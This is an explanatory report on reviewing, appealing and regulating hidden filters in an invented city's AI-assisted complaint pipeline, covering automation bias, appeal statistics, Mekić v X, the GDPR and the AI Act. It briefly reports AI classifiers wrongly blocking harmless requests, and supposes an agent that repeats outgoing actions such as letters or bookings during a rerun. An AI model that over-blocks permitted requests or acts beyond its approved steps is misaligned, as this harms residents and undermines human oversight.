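A city with fewer than 95 hours to spare has to choose. Suppose the 1,890 messages divide like this:

| Category | Dropped | Harmless | Harmless messages found per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous instructions | 300 | 255 | 17 |
| Threats and abuse | 600 | 360 | 12 |
| Attempts to manipulate the agent | 190 | 95 | 10 |
| Resembles spam | 800 | 280 | 7 |

In 45 hours, reviewers could read every message in the first two categories and recover 615 harmless ones. They would recover about 470 if they spent the same time on randomly chosen messages.

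A count gives equal weight to a planning objection and a remark about litter. Reviewers should start with messages that mention immediate danger, whatever their category, followed by those with a deadline and those that nobody else is likely to send. Software can look for planning reference numbers and words such as "tonight", but it will miss some messages, so every held message also needs a maximum wait, say one working day.

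Sorting the review queue only by the filter's score would be a mistake. Messages just above the threshold are probably harmless more often than the rest, but reviewing them first would have left the weedkiller complaint near the back, because it scored 0.91 against a threshold of 0.80.

The work also arrives unevenly. An average day brings 63 messages, which take a little over three hours to read. By the end of Monday, the messages from the weekend and Monday together take nine and a half hours, so one part-time reviewer can't meet the one-day limit. A national agency with a hundred times the city's mail would need about 59 full-time reviewers to read everything, and would depend much more heavily on the order in which messages are read.

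### Reviewers who agree with the machine

Human review adds little if the reviewer just confirms what the software decided. A reviewer who sees "threat, 0.91" before opening a message may look for a threat and find one. Psychologists call this tendency to follow a machine's suggestion "automation bias". A busy reviewer also has a reason to agree, since nobody asks for an explanation when a reviewer upholds the software's decision to drop a message.

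The city can detect extreme cases from its own figures. It knows from labelled samples that about 900 of the 1,890 dropped messages are harmful. If reviewers confirm 80% of the drops, or 1,512, at least 612 of the confirmed drops must be harmless.

Two cases at Meta show related failures in review and appeals. In the first, Meta automatically removed a video of the aftermath of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital in Gaza and then automatically rejected the user's appeal. Both decisions relied on a classifier score, so the appeal in effect repeated the original decision. In the second, a human reviewer wrongly added a cartoon about police violence in Colombia to a bank of forbidden images, and software then removed copies of it across the platform. Of the 215 users who appealed, 98% succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the Oversight Board took up the case, so the software could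 keep removing copies even though reviewers kept restoring them.

Neither case measures how often reviewers defer to a score, because one had no reviewer and in the other a person made the original mistake. To measure this, the city could slip 200 messages already known to be harmless into the review queue over a few months and show the filter's score with a random half of them. Reviewing them would take ten hours. If reviewers wrongly confirmed 5 of the 100 messages without scores and 30 of the 100 with them, the gap would be very unlikely to be due to chance. At those rates, showing scores would raise the number of harmless messages lost each month from about 50 to about 300, out of 990.

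The remedy takes little effort. The software can hide the score, the category and the filter's verdict until the reviewer has recorded a decision. It can still warn the reviewer about distressing content.

### What makes a review seem fair

People who lose an appeal are more likely to accept the result if they think the process was legitimate, but researchers disagree about how much a good process can achieve.

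Pan, Yakhmi and colleagues (2022) compared reviewers most directly in *Comparing the Perceived Legitimacy of Content Moderation Processes*. They showed 93 American Facebook users contentious posts, each with a randomly chosen decision to remove the post or leave it up. Each participant judged four decisions, one each attributed to paid contractors, an algorithm, a panel of experts and a jury of users. On a scale with a range of 20 points, expert panels scored 1.8 points higher for legitimacy than algorithms and 1.7 points higher than juries. Contractors did not differ significantly from any of the others.

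Whether participants agreed with the decision mattered far more. The gap between those who most disagreed with an outcome and those who most agreed was about 7.4 points, and it was similar regardless of who had supposedly made the decision.

About half of the participants (51%) chose the algorithm as the most impartial of the four, but 34% called it the least trustworthy, often because they thought it couldn't understand context. Some participants trusted it only if people could check its decisions or hear appeals.

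Simply adding an appeal process may not help. In *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020) ran a large online experiment with several forms of appeal against automated decisions. Compared with having no appeal, none of them made the decisions seem fairer, more accountable or more trustworthy, or made people feel more in control. Many participants who wrote appeals also challenged the use of automation, its inconsistency, or the whole aim of moderating content.

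Research on procedural justice gives more reason for optimism. The legal scholar Tom Tyler developed this theory largely from studies of courts and police. It holds that people accept unwelcome decisions more readily if they had a say, got an explanation, and were treated respectfully and even-handedly. *Procedural Justice and Self Governance on Twitter* (Katsaros, Tyler and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people whom Twitter had recently told to delete a post. Their ratings of overall fairness were more closely linked to how they rated Twitter's handling of the case (0.52, on a scale where 0 means no link) than to whether they agreed with the decision (0.35). People who felt fairly treated were also slightly less likely to break the rules again in the next 90 days.

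Pan found that the outcome outweighs the process, and Katsaros found the reverse. Much of the clash probably comes from what each study measured:

- **The people.** Pan's participants were bystanders with opinions about somebody else's post. Katsaros surveyed people who had gone through the process themselves.
- **The process.** Pan varied only a short description of who made the decision. Katsaros asked about seven features of the person's treatment, including respect and explanations.
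- **The result.** One of Pan's five questions asked whether participants were satisfied with how the decision was handled, which favours the outcome, although the other four gave consistent results. Katsaros asked whether the *process* was fair, so it would be surprising if views of the process had not mattered most.

Only Pan's study used random assignment. In Katsaros's survey, people who were furious about losing a post may have called Twitter disrespectful, unclear and biased because of that anger, which would look like evidence that process matters. Only 5.6% of those who saw the survey invitation started it. The effect on behaviour was also small, with perceived fairness and past violations together explaining 3% of the variation in who broke the rules again.

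On Nextdoor, where neighbours vote on removals, users cared roughly equally about the outcome and the process, according to emmarshall's *Psychology of Content Moderation*, lecture notes on a 2025 study by Katsaros, Nobo and Tyler. Those who felt fairly treated visited the site more often afterwards but had no fewer posts removed.

Vaccaro's result conflicts less with the Twitter survey than it seems to. Of Katsaros's seven features, having an opportunity to give one's point of view had the weakest link with fairness (0.42). Believing that Twitter had considered that view had a stronger link (0.55), and feeling respected had the strongest (0.64). An appeal form gives people the opportunity but can't show them that anyone considered what they wrote. *Incorporating Procedural Fairness in Flag Submissions on Social Media Platforms* (Shim and Jhaver, 2025), a later experiment, fits this reading.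 Among 2,936 people who reported someone else's post, those who had a text box felt they had more of a voice, but they were responding to the form, before anyone had made a decision.

*Online Content Moderation* (Katsaros, Kim and Tyler, 2023) reviews the research and argues that explanations, respect and a chance to be heard don't necessarily conflict with the use of algorithms. Software might provide some of these features.

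For the city, Pan's finding about outcomes matters most, because about half of the people its filter blocks should not have been blocked. They want the pothole fixed, and an apology is unlikely to satisfy them if nobody reads their message. A courteous explanation should matter more to the minority of appellants whose messages the city still refuses on appeal. Neither group closely resembles the people in these studies, none of whom was waiting for a public service.

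### How often appeals succeed

The largest set of appeals comes from the European Union, where the Digital Services Act lets users challenge platforms' decisions, first with the platform and then before independent dispute bodies. According to the European Commission, platforms have reversed 30% (about 50 million) of the 165 million decisions that users have appealed internally since that right took effect.

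The share of complaints that lead platforms to reverse a decision may be rising. Maynard's *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers* added up the very large platforms' own reports for the second half of 2025 and found that they had fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million of 45.3 million complaints, or 39.1%. TikTok, Meta and Google account for most of the total, so a change at one company could shift it. The reports also need to be read with caution. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) did not check the appeal figures, but it examined the eight largest social media platforms' reports for the same period and found problems in all of them, such as inconsistent or incomplete data. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

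Users do better before the independent bodies. The European Commission reports that in the first half of 2025, these bodies reviewed over 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok and overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the closed cases. The DSA Observatory's *State of Play of DSA Dispute Settlement* reports that one such body, User Rights, found the platform's decision unjustified in 84.4% of concluded proceedings.

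Some of these victories have nothing to do with whether the platform was right. When a platform doesn't hand over the disputed content, Appeals Centre Europe, another of the bodies, makes a "default decision" in the user's favour, as Appeals Centre Europe's *Transparency Report* (2026) explains. In the year to March 2026 it decided more than 10,000 disputes:

| Type of decision | Number | Decided for the user |
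|---|---|---|
| Content reviewed | Nearly 3,000 | 59% |
| Default | Over 7,000 | All, because the platform sent no content |
| Both together | Over 10,000 | About 88% |

The 59% comes from RTÉ, the Irish broadcaster, and the number of defaults comes from the DSA Observatory. Most of the combined 88% reflects missing paperwork, so it is a poor measure of platforms' mistakes.

Even the 59% figure combines wrongful removals with false negatives, where a platform left up content it should have removed. In 1,400 cases, a user had complained that a platform left up alleged hate speech, and the Centre overturned 70% of those decisions, according to Euronews (2026). If these cases are among the 3,000 that the Centre reviewed, it overturned about 49% of the decisions in all other disputes.

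Suspended users fare worst. By the end of March 2026, the Centre had received more than 5,000 eligible disputes about suspensions but had seen the relevant content in fewer than 150. The Centre asks platforms for the last post from the account that led to a moderation decision, but they are usually unable or unwilling to supply it, according to Tech Policy Press' *The DSA's Sleeping Giant Is Waking Up*. Platforms, regulators and dispute bodies are discussing common standards to fix this. A default decision does little for these users because the Centre's decisions don't bind the platforms.

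If a city's filter dropped a message and the city deleted it before the appeal, the city would be in the same position as the platforms. It could rule in the resident's favor by default, but it still wouldn't know what the complaint was.

### An overturn rate is not an error rate

The overturn rate is the share of appealed decisions that reviewers reverse. In the city's example, 99 of the 117 appeals succeed, an overturn rate of 85%, but only 52% of the drops are wrong. The overturn rate is higher because people who know their message was harmless are more likely to appeal.

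Let p be the filter's precision, a the share of wrongly filtered people who appeal, and b the share of rightly filtered people who do. If reviewers make no mistakes,

overturn rate = (1 − p) × a / [(1 − p) × a + p × b].

With p = 0.48, a = 0.10 and b = 0.02, this gives about 85%. The overturn rate equals the error rate only if a and b are equal, which there is no reason to expect.

The same filter can produce a low overturn rate. If spammers' software automatically appealed against half of the 900 correct drops, there would be 549 appeals and still 99 reversals, for an overturn rate of 18%. Poor reviewing can also lower the rate. With the original 117 appeals, if reviewers wrongly rejected 40 of the 99 valid ones, the rate would fall from 85% to 50%, and the filter would look better even though its decisions had not changed.

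If the filter removes messages without notifying anyone, nobody appeals. The city could then truthfully report that it reversed no decisions all year, even while losing 990 harmless messages a month.

Reversals do at least give a minimum number of wrong decisions. In the EU figures, platforms admitted to about 50 million wrong or partly wrong decisions, not counting any that went unchallenged. A very high reversal rate for a single rule is also a good reason to inspect it, as the Colombian cartoon shows. But to judge whether its appeals work, the city should compare successful appeals with the number of wrong drops it estimates from its random sample. Here, appeals corrected 99 of an estimated 990 wrong drops, or one in ten.

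### What AI providers offer

Appeals against AI companies' filters are less developed. Researchers at the University of Chicago read the policies of 14 popular generative AI tools and found that most listed forbidden content carefully, but few explained how to report a problem or appeal. They also analysed more than a thousand Reddit posts about moderation by such tools. Users generally said the tools blocked obviously malicious material well, but they complained about blocked fiction and art, different results for identical requests, generic explanations, and appeals that were very slow where they existed. Because people mostly post about filters when something has gone wrong, the posts are better evidence of what kinds of problems occur than of how often they occur.

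Anthropic's app users can report a wrongly blocked request mainly through a "Send feedback" button. The company uses these reports to make its safeguards narrower, which may help the next user, but it doesn't promise to reconsider the particular request. The user can immediately edit the message or send it to a less capable model. People with a legitimate defensive purpose in cybersecurity can apply to a verification programme for Anthropic's Opus models. That wouldn't help the city, whose question about weedkiller is about toxicology. In biology, Anthropic has said only that it plans to consider wider access for researchers.

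The city might also pay for the refusal, because Anthropic places toxicology under biology, one of the categories where it charges even if the model has written nothing. If the classifier stops the model partway through an answer, Anthropic charges for the input and the partial output in every category. A fallback answer costs extra, although the company usually gives a credit for part of the duplicated processing. The billing rules make no exception for requests that turn out to be harmless. If an agent automatically resends a 50,000-word case file five times, the city could pay for a quarter of a million words without getting an answer, so it should cap retries.

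OpenAI offers something closer to an appeal, but mainly against restrictions on access. A customer cut off over suspected cybersecurity misuse can wait out the seven-day period or ask support to restore access sooner. OpenAI sets no deadline for support to reply, so the reply may come too late to help. If OpenAI cut off the whole organisation because of one resident, all of the about 23,000 messages the city receives in a week would have to wait or go to another model. Giving each resident a separate identifier is worth more to the city than the appeal because it makes such a cutoff less likely.

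OpenAI also has a programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, for reviewed customers who do sensitive security work. Approval is specific to the person or service, the model and the product, so permission to use one model doesn't carry over to another.

For enforcement in general, OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* (2026) gives an email address for appeals and promises to reverse the action if an appeal succeeds. The earlier steps are discretionary, since the company says it "may notify" the user and "may reassess" the decision. It also warns that it may act against people who misuse the complaints process, for example by submitting plainly unfounded reports. This protects reviewers from large numbers of bad appeals, but it could deter a user who isn't sure of the rules.

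All of these routes are for the provider's customers. When a provider's classifier stops a resident's complaint, the resident has no account with the provider and probably doesn't know its name. The city has to raise the matter for them. It also needs a way to finish the case without the provider, usually by giving the question to a staff member who can look up the weedkiller.

### An appeal procedure for the city

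Even if staff read every held message, they will sometimes get it wrong, and filters later in the pipeline will still act without them. The city therefore needs an appeal that works for people with no idea how the pipeline is built:

1. **Accept any reply as an appeal.** A resident can answer the notice or ring, and doesn't have to name a rule. An optional question should ask whether they were quoting or reporting somebody else's words. When Meta added a similar option for posts removed as hate speech, eight in ten appellants used it, out of more than seven million in February 2024. One in five of those said they had meant to raise awareness.
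2. **Sort appeals the same day.** Those about danger or a deadline go first. Where the law allows, the city should postpone any decision that the missing message could affect.
3. **Give the appeal to a different person.** This reviewer reads the whole message and its attachments before seeing the filter's verdict or the first reviewer's.
4. **Get a second opinion before refusing.** In the example this applies to only 18 appeals a month, or three hours' work at ten minutes each.
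5. **Answer the sender's point.** If a resident wrote that the safety sheet came from the manufacturer, the reply should deal with that. Urgent appeals need an answer within one working day and others within five.
6. **Release the message properly.** The city has to exempt it from the filter that stopped it, or the filter will stop it again. It can't switch off the provider's classifiers in the same way, so a case officer should handle the message by hand if those block it too.
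7. **Redo whatever relied on the gap.** The log shows which later steps worked without the message.

Most social media appeals don't include this last step, because restoring the post largely settles the matter. In a pipeline, the released complaint goes into the archive, but the playground ranking and the monthly report stay wrong until someone corrects them.

The city can start from the log entry for the weedkiller complaint, which leads to the archive search of 24 June. It can then follow the agent's note to the ranking and the report. While it checks the note, ranking and report, it should mark them as under correction and hold any inspection list that hasn't gone out.

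The city should then run the ranking twice with the current software, once with the complaint and once without. Comparing a new ranking with the old one is not enough, because the model may have changed since, and agents can give different answers to the same input. Suppose the playground comes 37th out of 40 without the complaint and third with it, and repeated runs give similar results. Then the complaint made the difference, and an officer can move the inspection forward. If the order hardly changes, the city records that and takes no further action.

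An agent that repeats all its steps during a rerun might write to the neighbour a second time or book another inspection, so the surrounding code should turn every outgoing action into a draft for a person to approve. Corrected reports should go to everyone who received the original, with the change marked, because readers are unlikely to compare two versions of a long report.

Some decisions can't be rerun, as Ray Kennedy found with his neighbour's planning permission. The city can then tell the person what happened, explain any remaining way to challenge the decision, and consider compensation. Early review takes much less work. Nothing in the pipeline relied on the missing weedkiller complaint until 24 June, so if a reviewer had released it at any time in the three weeks before then, nothing would have needed rerunning.

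The reviewer should also look for other people with the same problem. The log contains a hash of the attached safety sheet, so a quick search will find every message the filter stopped that had an identical copy attached. A person can then read those messages without waiting for their senders to appeal.

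## Legal duties that apply to hidden filtering

Whether the invented city must notify residents, keep logs or hear appeals depends on where it is and what kind of service it runs. In the European Union, the Digital Services Act deals most directly with hidden moderation, but it doesn't cover most filters inside a pipeline. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers many more. A European operator should check these two laws first and then the AI Act, whose most relevant duties don't apply yet.

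### The Digital Services Act

The Act covers intermediary services, which carry or store other people's information, and it asks more of some types than of others:

| Article | Who must comply | Main duty |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | All intermediary services | Describe in the terms of service how they restrict users' content, including any use of algorithms and human review |
| 17 | Hosting services, which store information at a user's request | Give the user a statement of reasons for each restriction |
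| 20 | Online platforms, which also spread that information to the public | Accept free complaints for at least six months |
| 21 | Online platforms | Deal in good faith with a certified outside dispute body that the user chooses |

Articles 20 and 21 do not apply to firms with fewer than 50 staff and a turnover of up to €10 million, unless they run a very large platform.

Article 17 of the Act (Council of the EU, 2022) requires a service to give a statement of reasons when it removes, blocks or demotes content, or suspends accounts or payments, because it considers the content illegal or contrary to its terms. The statement must describe the restriction, the facts behind it, any use of automation, the rule that the content broke and the ways to challenge the decision. *Towards More Granular Reasoning* points out that the Act sets no benchmark for how specific the statement must be.

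A hosting service may leave out the statement in only three situations:

- It has no electronic contact details for the user.
- The content is deceptive, high-volume and commercial, which covers much ordinary spam.
- An authority ordered the restriction. The service must then normally tell the user about the order instead.

Article 17 has no exception for security. A platform that secretly demotes a persistent troll breaks it even if a notice would help the troll get round the filter. The duty starts no later than the day of the restriction, so a platform probably can't delay its notices by a day to slow down attackers.

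The six-month period for complaints starts when the platform informs the user, so it never starts if the platform stays silent. Qualified staff must supervise decisions on complaints, and software can't make them alone. If a platform deleted removed posts after 30 days, as the city plans to do with dropped messages, it would have no post to review when a user complained in the last five months.

The outside dispute body normally has 90 days to decide, or up to 180 in very complex cases. Users pay little or nothing, and if the platform loses, it pays the body's fees. Users can also go to court at any stage.

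### Why most pipelines fall outside the Act

The city's inbox is unlikely to count as a hosting service, let alone an online platform, because a resident who emails a complaint isn't asking the city to store it on their behalf, and the city doesn't publish it. The same is true of a company's customer service inbox. The city also owes no statement to the author of a web page that a filter removes from an agent's search results, because the author isn't a user of the city's service.

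Publishing the complaints could change this. Suppose the city shows residents' reports on a public map, and its filter hides the weedkiller report for breaking the map's terms. The city might then be running an online platform and have to give the resident reasons for hiding the report. The city could reply that the Act covers services normally provided for payment, and that a free municipal map isn't one. A company that hosts public customer reviews would have a harder time making that argument.

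Article 17 also fits AI providers poorly, because a provider's classifier that stops an answer withholds text the model would have generated, not something a user had stored.

### Mekić v X under the Digital Services Act

On 11 October 2023, Danny Mekić, a Dutch legal academic and privacy activist with more than 20,000 followers on X, posted a criticism of an EU plan to scan private chats for child abuse material. The post linked to a news story whose headline contained the Dutch word for child pornography. X's software flagged the post and restricted his whole account. X stopped suggesting the account when people typed his name, left his posts out of search results and stopped showing them in the timelines of people who didn't follow him.

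X did not tell him about the restriction. He learned of it two days later from users who couldn't find him. On 16 October X reviewed the restriction, found it unjustified and lifted it, again without telling him. It answered his emails with an automatic message and later with general statements about its policies. X's lawyers identified the post only in January 2024, after he had gone to court.

Mekić sued twice and represented himself both times. In the small-claims case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) found on 5 July that X had breached Article 17. X argued that it had restricted an account, not specific content, but the court reasoned that hiding an account also hides each post in it. The court found all three messages X relied on inadequate. The automatic reply didn't mention any restriction. The November email was too general, and X couldn't prove that Mekić had received it. The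 January letter left out the extent of the restriction and how to challenge it.

X also argued that it handles too many posts to explain every decision. The court rejected this because the Act demands more of large platforms. In *The DSA's first shadow banning case*, Leerssen (2024) notes that Article 17 contains no general proportionality test to support such a defence. Leerssen shares the concern that explanations are costly and could help spammers, but considers it mostly theoretical while so many platforms don't comply at all.

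Despite these findings, the court refused to declare that X had acted unlawfully or to order a statement of reasons, because Mekić now knew the reasons and had claimed no harm from the breach. It did order X to give him an effective contact point under Article 12, which entitles users to a means of contact that isn't purely automated. X would owe €100 for each day it failed to comply, up to €100,000.

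He also received $1.87, the part of his subscription fee that covered the restricted days. Leerssen calls this the first damages award under the Act, but the court based it on breach of contract. The court considered X's terms unfair to consumers because they let the company withdraw paid features at any time and for any reason. X complained at the hearing that the small-claims procedure allows no appeal.

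This restriction was unusually easy to prove because anyone could test for it by typing Mekić's name into the search box. Leerssen warns that users may struggle to prove that a recommendation system has demoted their posts.

### Access and automated decisions under the GDPR

The GDPR applies to nearly any organisation that processes personal data, whether or not it publishes anything, so it covers the city's inbox. Article 15 lets people obtain a copy of their data and find out how the organisation uses it, normally within a month. Article 22 restricts decisions that software makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. An organisation may make such decisions only if they are necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises them or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention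 and contest the decision. It must also provide meaningful information about the logic involved.

The EU's Court of Justice interpreted "decision" broadly in *SCHUFA* (2023). A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied a negative automated assessment. The court held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. Otherwise the agency could say it had made no decision, and the lender couldn't explain the score.

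A similar gap could arise between a city and its AI provider. If the city drops every message that the provider's classifier scores above 0.80, the score in effect determines which messages get through. The comparison isn't exact, because SCHUFA handled personal data for its own purposes, while an AI provider usually processes the city's mail on the city's instructions. In that arrangement, the city is responsible for the decision.

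*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) dealt with what an explanation must contain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that the customer could demand an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Showing how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but a complex formula would not be. For example, the city could tell the resident with the weedkiller complaint that the filter would have let the message through if it had had no attachment. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the disputed information to a court or regulator, which weighs the competing interests.

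### What X had to disclose

In Mekić's second case, the Amsterdam District Court (2024) applied Articles 15 and 22 to the same restriction. It held on 4 July 2024 that X had made an automated decision with a significant effect. X argued that people had set the system's parameters, but the court asked whether a person had taken part in the decision itself. A later review counts as human involvement only if the reviewer considers all the relevant data and has the authority to change the result.

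The court found the effect significant because Mekić used the account professionally. A suspected link to child abuse could also have led to a report to a US organisation and trouble entering the US, though the court found insufficient evidence that X had made such a report. It held that X should have told him about the restriction when imposing it.

X had to give him:

- the personal data it held, with enough context to check it, and the names of those who had received it
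- the factors behind the automated decision, in enough detail for him to challenge it
- the reputation scores and labels for his account
- his entries in Guano, X's chronological record of actions on an account.

Mekić hadn't asked for X's algorithm, and the court didn't order X to reveal it. The court refused his request about a blacklist because he couldn't show that he was on one. X had a month to comply before a penalty of €4,000 a day began.

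In August 2024, X offered the user some information if he signed a non-disclosure agreement, according to Pinsent Masons' *Dutch court emphasises need for transparency in digital moderation decisions*. He refused, and the court later upheld the penalty. When the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on 14 April 2026, he had received only about 10% of his data, according to MLex's *X must grant user access to his own data* (2026).

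X had by then released the Guano notes with large parts blacked out. The appeal judges read the full notes and rejected most of the redactions, according to ICTRecht's *Data & Privacy Case Law Blog* (2026). X had warned that the labels could help people evade its moderation and spam filters, but it hadn't shown a concrete risk from giving them to this user. It could withhold employees' names. It could also withhold the exact times of automated actions, though not the dates, because the times could show bot operators how fast its systems react. In *Antwoorden Kamervragen over de rechtelijke uitspraak*, Dutch state secretary for justice van Bruggen (2026) told parliament that the ruling applies existing law to one case and doesn't reinterpret Article 15.

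Under the ruling, a European city could probably omit the reviewer's name and the exact second the filter acted from the record it shows a resident. It could withhold the score only if it could explain how revealing it would cause harm. A general fear that scores help attackers would not be enough. An access request should pause the 30-day deletion of the message, or the city might destroy the text while preparing its answer.

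### Is dropping a complaint a significant decision?

Article 22 doesn't cover every automated block. *Belgian case regarding payment of damages for shadowbanning a politician by META* (Stolle, 2024) describes a case in which Meta deleted a politician's posts, put warnings on his Facebook page and secretly reduced its reach. The Ghent Court of Appeal held that only the reduced reach affected him significantly, because politicians depend on reaching people. That restriction was unlawful because nobody at Meta had taken part in the decision and he couldn't contest it.

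According to Leerssen, the politician received €27,279.03, far more than Mekić. The compensation included the cost of advertising to his own followers. However, he couldn't prove that the restriction had continued after 2021. He showed that his reach was still far below its 2020 level, but Meta replied that many other factors affect reach.

In Mekić's data case, the court used European guidelines under which an effect must be important enough to deserve attention. An effect may qualify if it could substantially change a person's circumstances, behaviour or choices, lasts a long time, or excludes people. Applied to the city's mail, this would probably give the following results:

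| Dropped message | Significant effect on the sender? |
|---|---|
| Pothole report | Almost certainly not, since the sender loses little and others will report it |
| Weedkiller complaint | Uncertain, but more likely if the sender's own child uses the playground |
| Planning objection with a deadline | Probably, since the sender loses a say in a decision that may be final |
| Application for housing benefit | Yes, if the drop leads to a refusal or a long delay |

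These are predictions, because the rulings concern credit checks and social media. Ray Kennedy's lost objections in Rochdale would probably have qualified on this reading.

A filter that looks for threats doesn't identify which messages have deadlines, so the city can't simply exempt the important ones. The city usually has neither a contract with residents nor their explicit consent, so to drop significant messages automatically it would need a law that authorises this and protects the people affected. It can avoid the problem by having staff read flagged messages before dropping them, provided that the staff make the decision themselves. If they almost always confirm the score, a resident could cite *SCHUFA* and argue that the software had made the decision.

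Article 22 is much less useful for filtering later in the pipeline. A product safety sheet contains no personal data about the resident, so removing it from the agent's search results may not count as a decision about the resident, even if the removal changes the city's reply. Neither Article 22 nor the Digital Services Act clearly requires the city to disclose such a removal.

### The AI Act's delayed duties

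The AI Act imposes duties on logs, oversight and explanations only for systems it classes as high-risk. It distinguishes the provider, which develops a system, from the deployer, which uses it. A city that builds its own filter on a supplier's model could be both.

| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically |
| 14 | People must be able to oversee the system, understand its limits and override it |
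| 19 | The provider keeps the logs under its control for at least six months |
| 26 | The deployer assigns competent people to oversee the system, keeps the logs under its control for at least six months, and tells people when it uses certain systems to make or support decisions about them |
| 86 | A person significantly affected by certain decisions can ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision |

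Zhao notes that Article 14 also requires overseers to be able to stay aware of automation bias. This requirement supports hiding the filter's score from reviewers until they have decided.

These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, came into force six days earlier, according to the law firm Cooley. It postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the sensitive uses listed in Annex III of the Act, according to the National Law Review. For AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, it postponed them to 2 August 2028, according to the trade association Leaseurope. As of December 2026, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26 therefore don't yet bind operators of high-risk systems. Article 86 is in a different chapter but depends on the Annex III classification, so it probably has no practical effect before December 2027 either.

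Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) adds that the amendments extend the legal basis for processing personal data to detect certain kinds of bias. This could help an operator compare a filter's errors across ethnic groups.

Annex III covers AI that filters job applications, assesses whether people qualify for essential public benefits or prioritizes emergency calls. A company that uses software to reject applicants would normally be covered. The city's filter probably wouldn't be, because it looks for spam and threats in complaints about potholes and noise. That could change if the city also used it to sort benefit claims. The Act exempts some systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, and a simple spam check on job applications might qualify. The exemption never applies to a system that profiles people.

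The city's plan to keep log fields for two years would easily meet the six-month minimum.

### The United States

The closest American equivalents to Article 17 are two state laws from 2021 aimed at large social media companies. Texas requires platforms with more than 50 million monthly U.S. users to notify users when their content is removed, explain why, and decide appeals within 14 days, not counting weekends. Florida requires platforms to give notice within seven days of a removal or shadowban, with a "thorough rationale" and an explanation of how they found the content.

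Two federal appeals courts disagreed about whether these duties violate the platforms' freedom of speech. One upheld the Texas rules, while the other found Florida's demand for explanations too burdensome, partly because each violation could cost up to $100,000. In *Moody v NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court set aside both rulings because neither court had considered the full range of services the laws might cover. The Court gave the example of how an email provider like Gmail filters incoming messages. It told the lower courts to ask whether the required explanations would unduly burden the platforms' expression, but didn't answer that question itself.

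Two months later, in *X Corp v Bonta*, another appeals court held that part of a California law was probably unconstitutional. The law made platforms report how they define and moderate categories such as hate speech. Those were public reports, not notices to individual users, so the ruling doesn't settle whether the Texas and Florida duties are valid.

Neither state law would cover a city's complaint inbox. The US Constitution wouldn't help either, because the Supreme Court held in *Minnesota State Board for Community Colleges v. Knight* (1984) that government officials have no constitutional duty to listen to the public. A resident who wanted to know what happened to a complaint would usually have to rely on the state's public records law.

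### European enforcement

Regulators have done less than private litigants to enforce the right to individual notices. In 2024 the European Commission began investigating Facebook and Instagram, including their compliance with Article 17. In October 2025 it reached the preliminary view that their appeal systems break the Act because they don't let users attach evidence or explain why they disagree. The company can respond to this view, which isn't a finding of guilt.

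The Commission's first fine under the Act, €120 million for X in December 2025, was for misleading verification badges, a poor advertising archive and obstacles to researchers. It did not concern notices or appeals. *Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (Tessa, Amram and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier proceedings against X, TikTok and Meta, which also focus mainly on other matters, such as illegal content, researchers' access to data and risks to children.

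Mekić also asked the Dutch consumer regulator to act against X. The regulator refused in March 2025, partly because he already had a civil case under way, according to the members of parliament who questioned van Bruggen about it. Van Bruggen replied that the regulator sets its own priorities and may take a pending case into account. A user's lawsuit may therefore make a regulator less likely to investigate the same practice on behalf of other users.

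### The duties applied to the complaint pipeline

The GDPR is the law most likely to matter in December 2026 for a city or company in the EU that handles complaints privately. The company in the table is assumed to run a similar pipeline for its customers' complaints.

| Duty | City | Private firm |
|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act, Article 14: explain restrictions in the terms | Probably not, unless it publishes residents' reports | Not for a private inbox, but yes for a public forum or review page |
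| Article 17: statement of reasons | Same as above | Same as above, with the exception for deceptive bulk advertising |
| Articles 20 and 21: complaints and outside disputes | Same as above | Only for a public platform, and not if the firm is small |
| GDPR, Article 15: access to personal data | Yes, including log entries about the resident | Yes, including log entries about the customer |
| GDPR, Article 22: automated decisions | If the effect is significant, it needs an authorising law or genuine human review | If the effect is significant, it needs a valid exception or genuine human review |
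| AI Act, Articles 12, 14, 19 and 26: logs and oversight | From 2 December 2027, if the pipeline handles uses such as benefit claims | From 2 December 2027, if it handles uses such as job applications |
| AI Act, Article 86: explanation | Probably from the same date, for significant decisions | Probably from the same date, for significant decisions |
| Texas and Florida notice laws, for a US operator | No | Only for very large social media platforms, and only if the courts uphold them |

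## Letting outsiders check the filter

Rights to notice, access and appeal help one person find out about one decision, but a journalist, regulator or residents' group may want to know how a filter treats everyone. They can read the records the filter's owner publishes, or send test messages through the filter and see which arrive. Records can cover every decision, but outsiders have to trust the owner to report them accurately. Testing avoids relying on the owner's word, though it covers only the cases the tester thinks to try.

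### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The largest public collection of such records is the DSA Transparency Database, which the European Commission opened in September 2023. The Digital Services Act requires online platforms to send it their statements of reasons. *Automated Transparency* (2024) explains that the database receives decisions individually and continuously, unlike the periodic reports in which platforms publish totals. Each entry gives the type of restriction, the ground for it, the dates of the post and the decision, and whether software found the post or decided what to do about it. Entries don't include the post itself, so nobody can use the database to judge whether a decision was right.

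Outsiders can still check whether the records make sense. In *From Reports to Reality*, Sekwenz, Wagner and de Bruijn (2025) check whether the figures in a report add up, whether different records of the same activity agree, and whether figures stay comparable over time. Instagram's first report under the Act gave a total of 76.3 million removals, but the categories it listed came to only 4.9 million. Spam probably explains much of the gap, because it was not listed separately until the second report, where it accounted for 29.6 million of 37.0 million removals.

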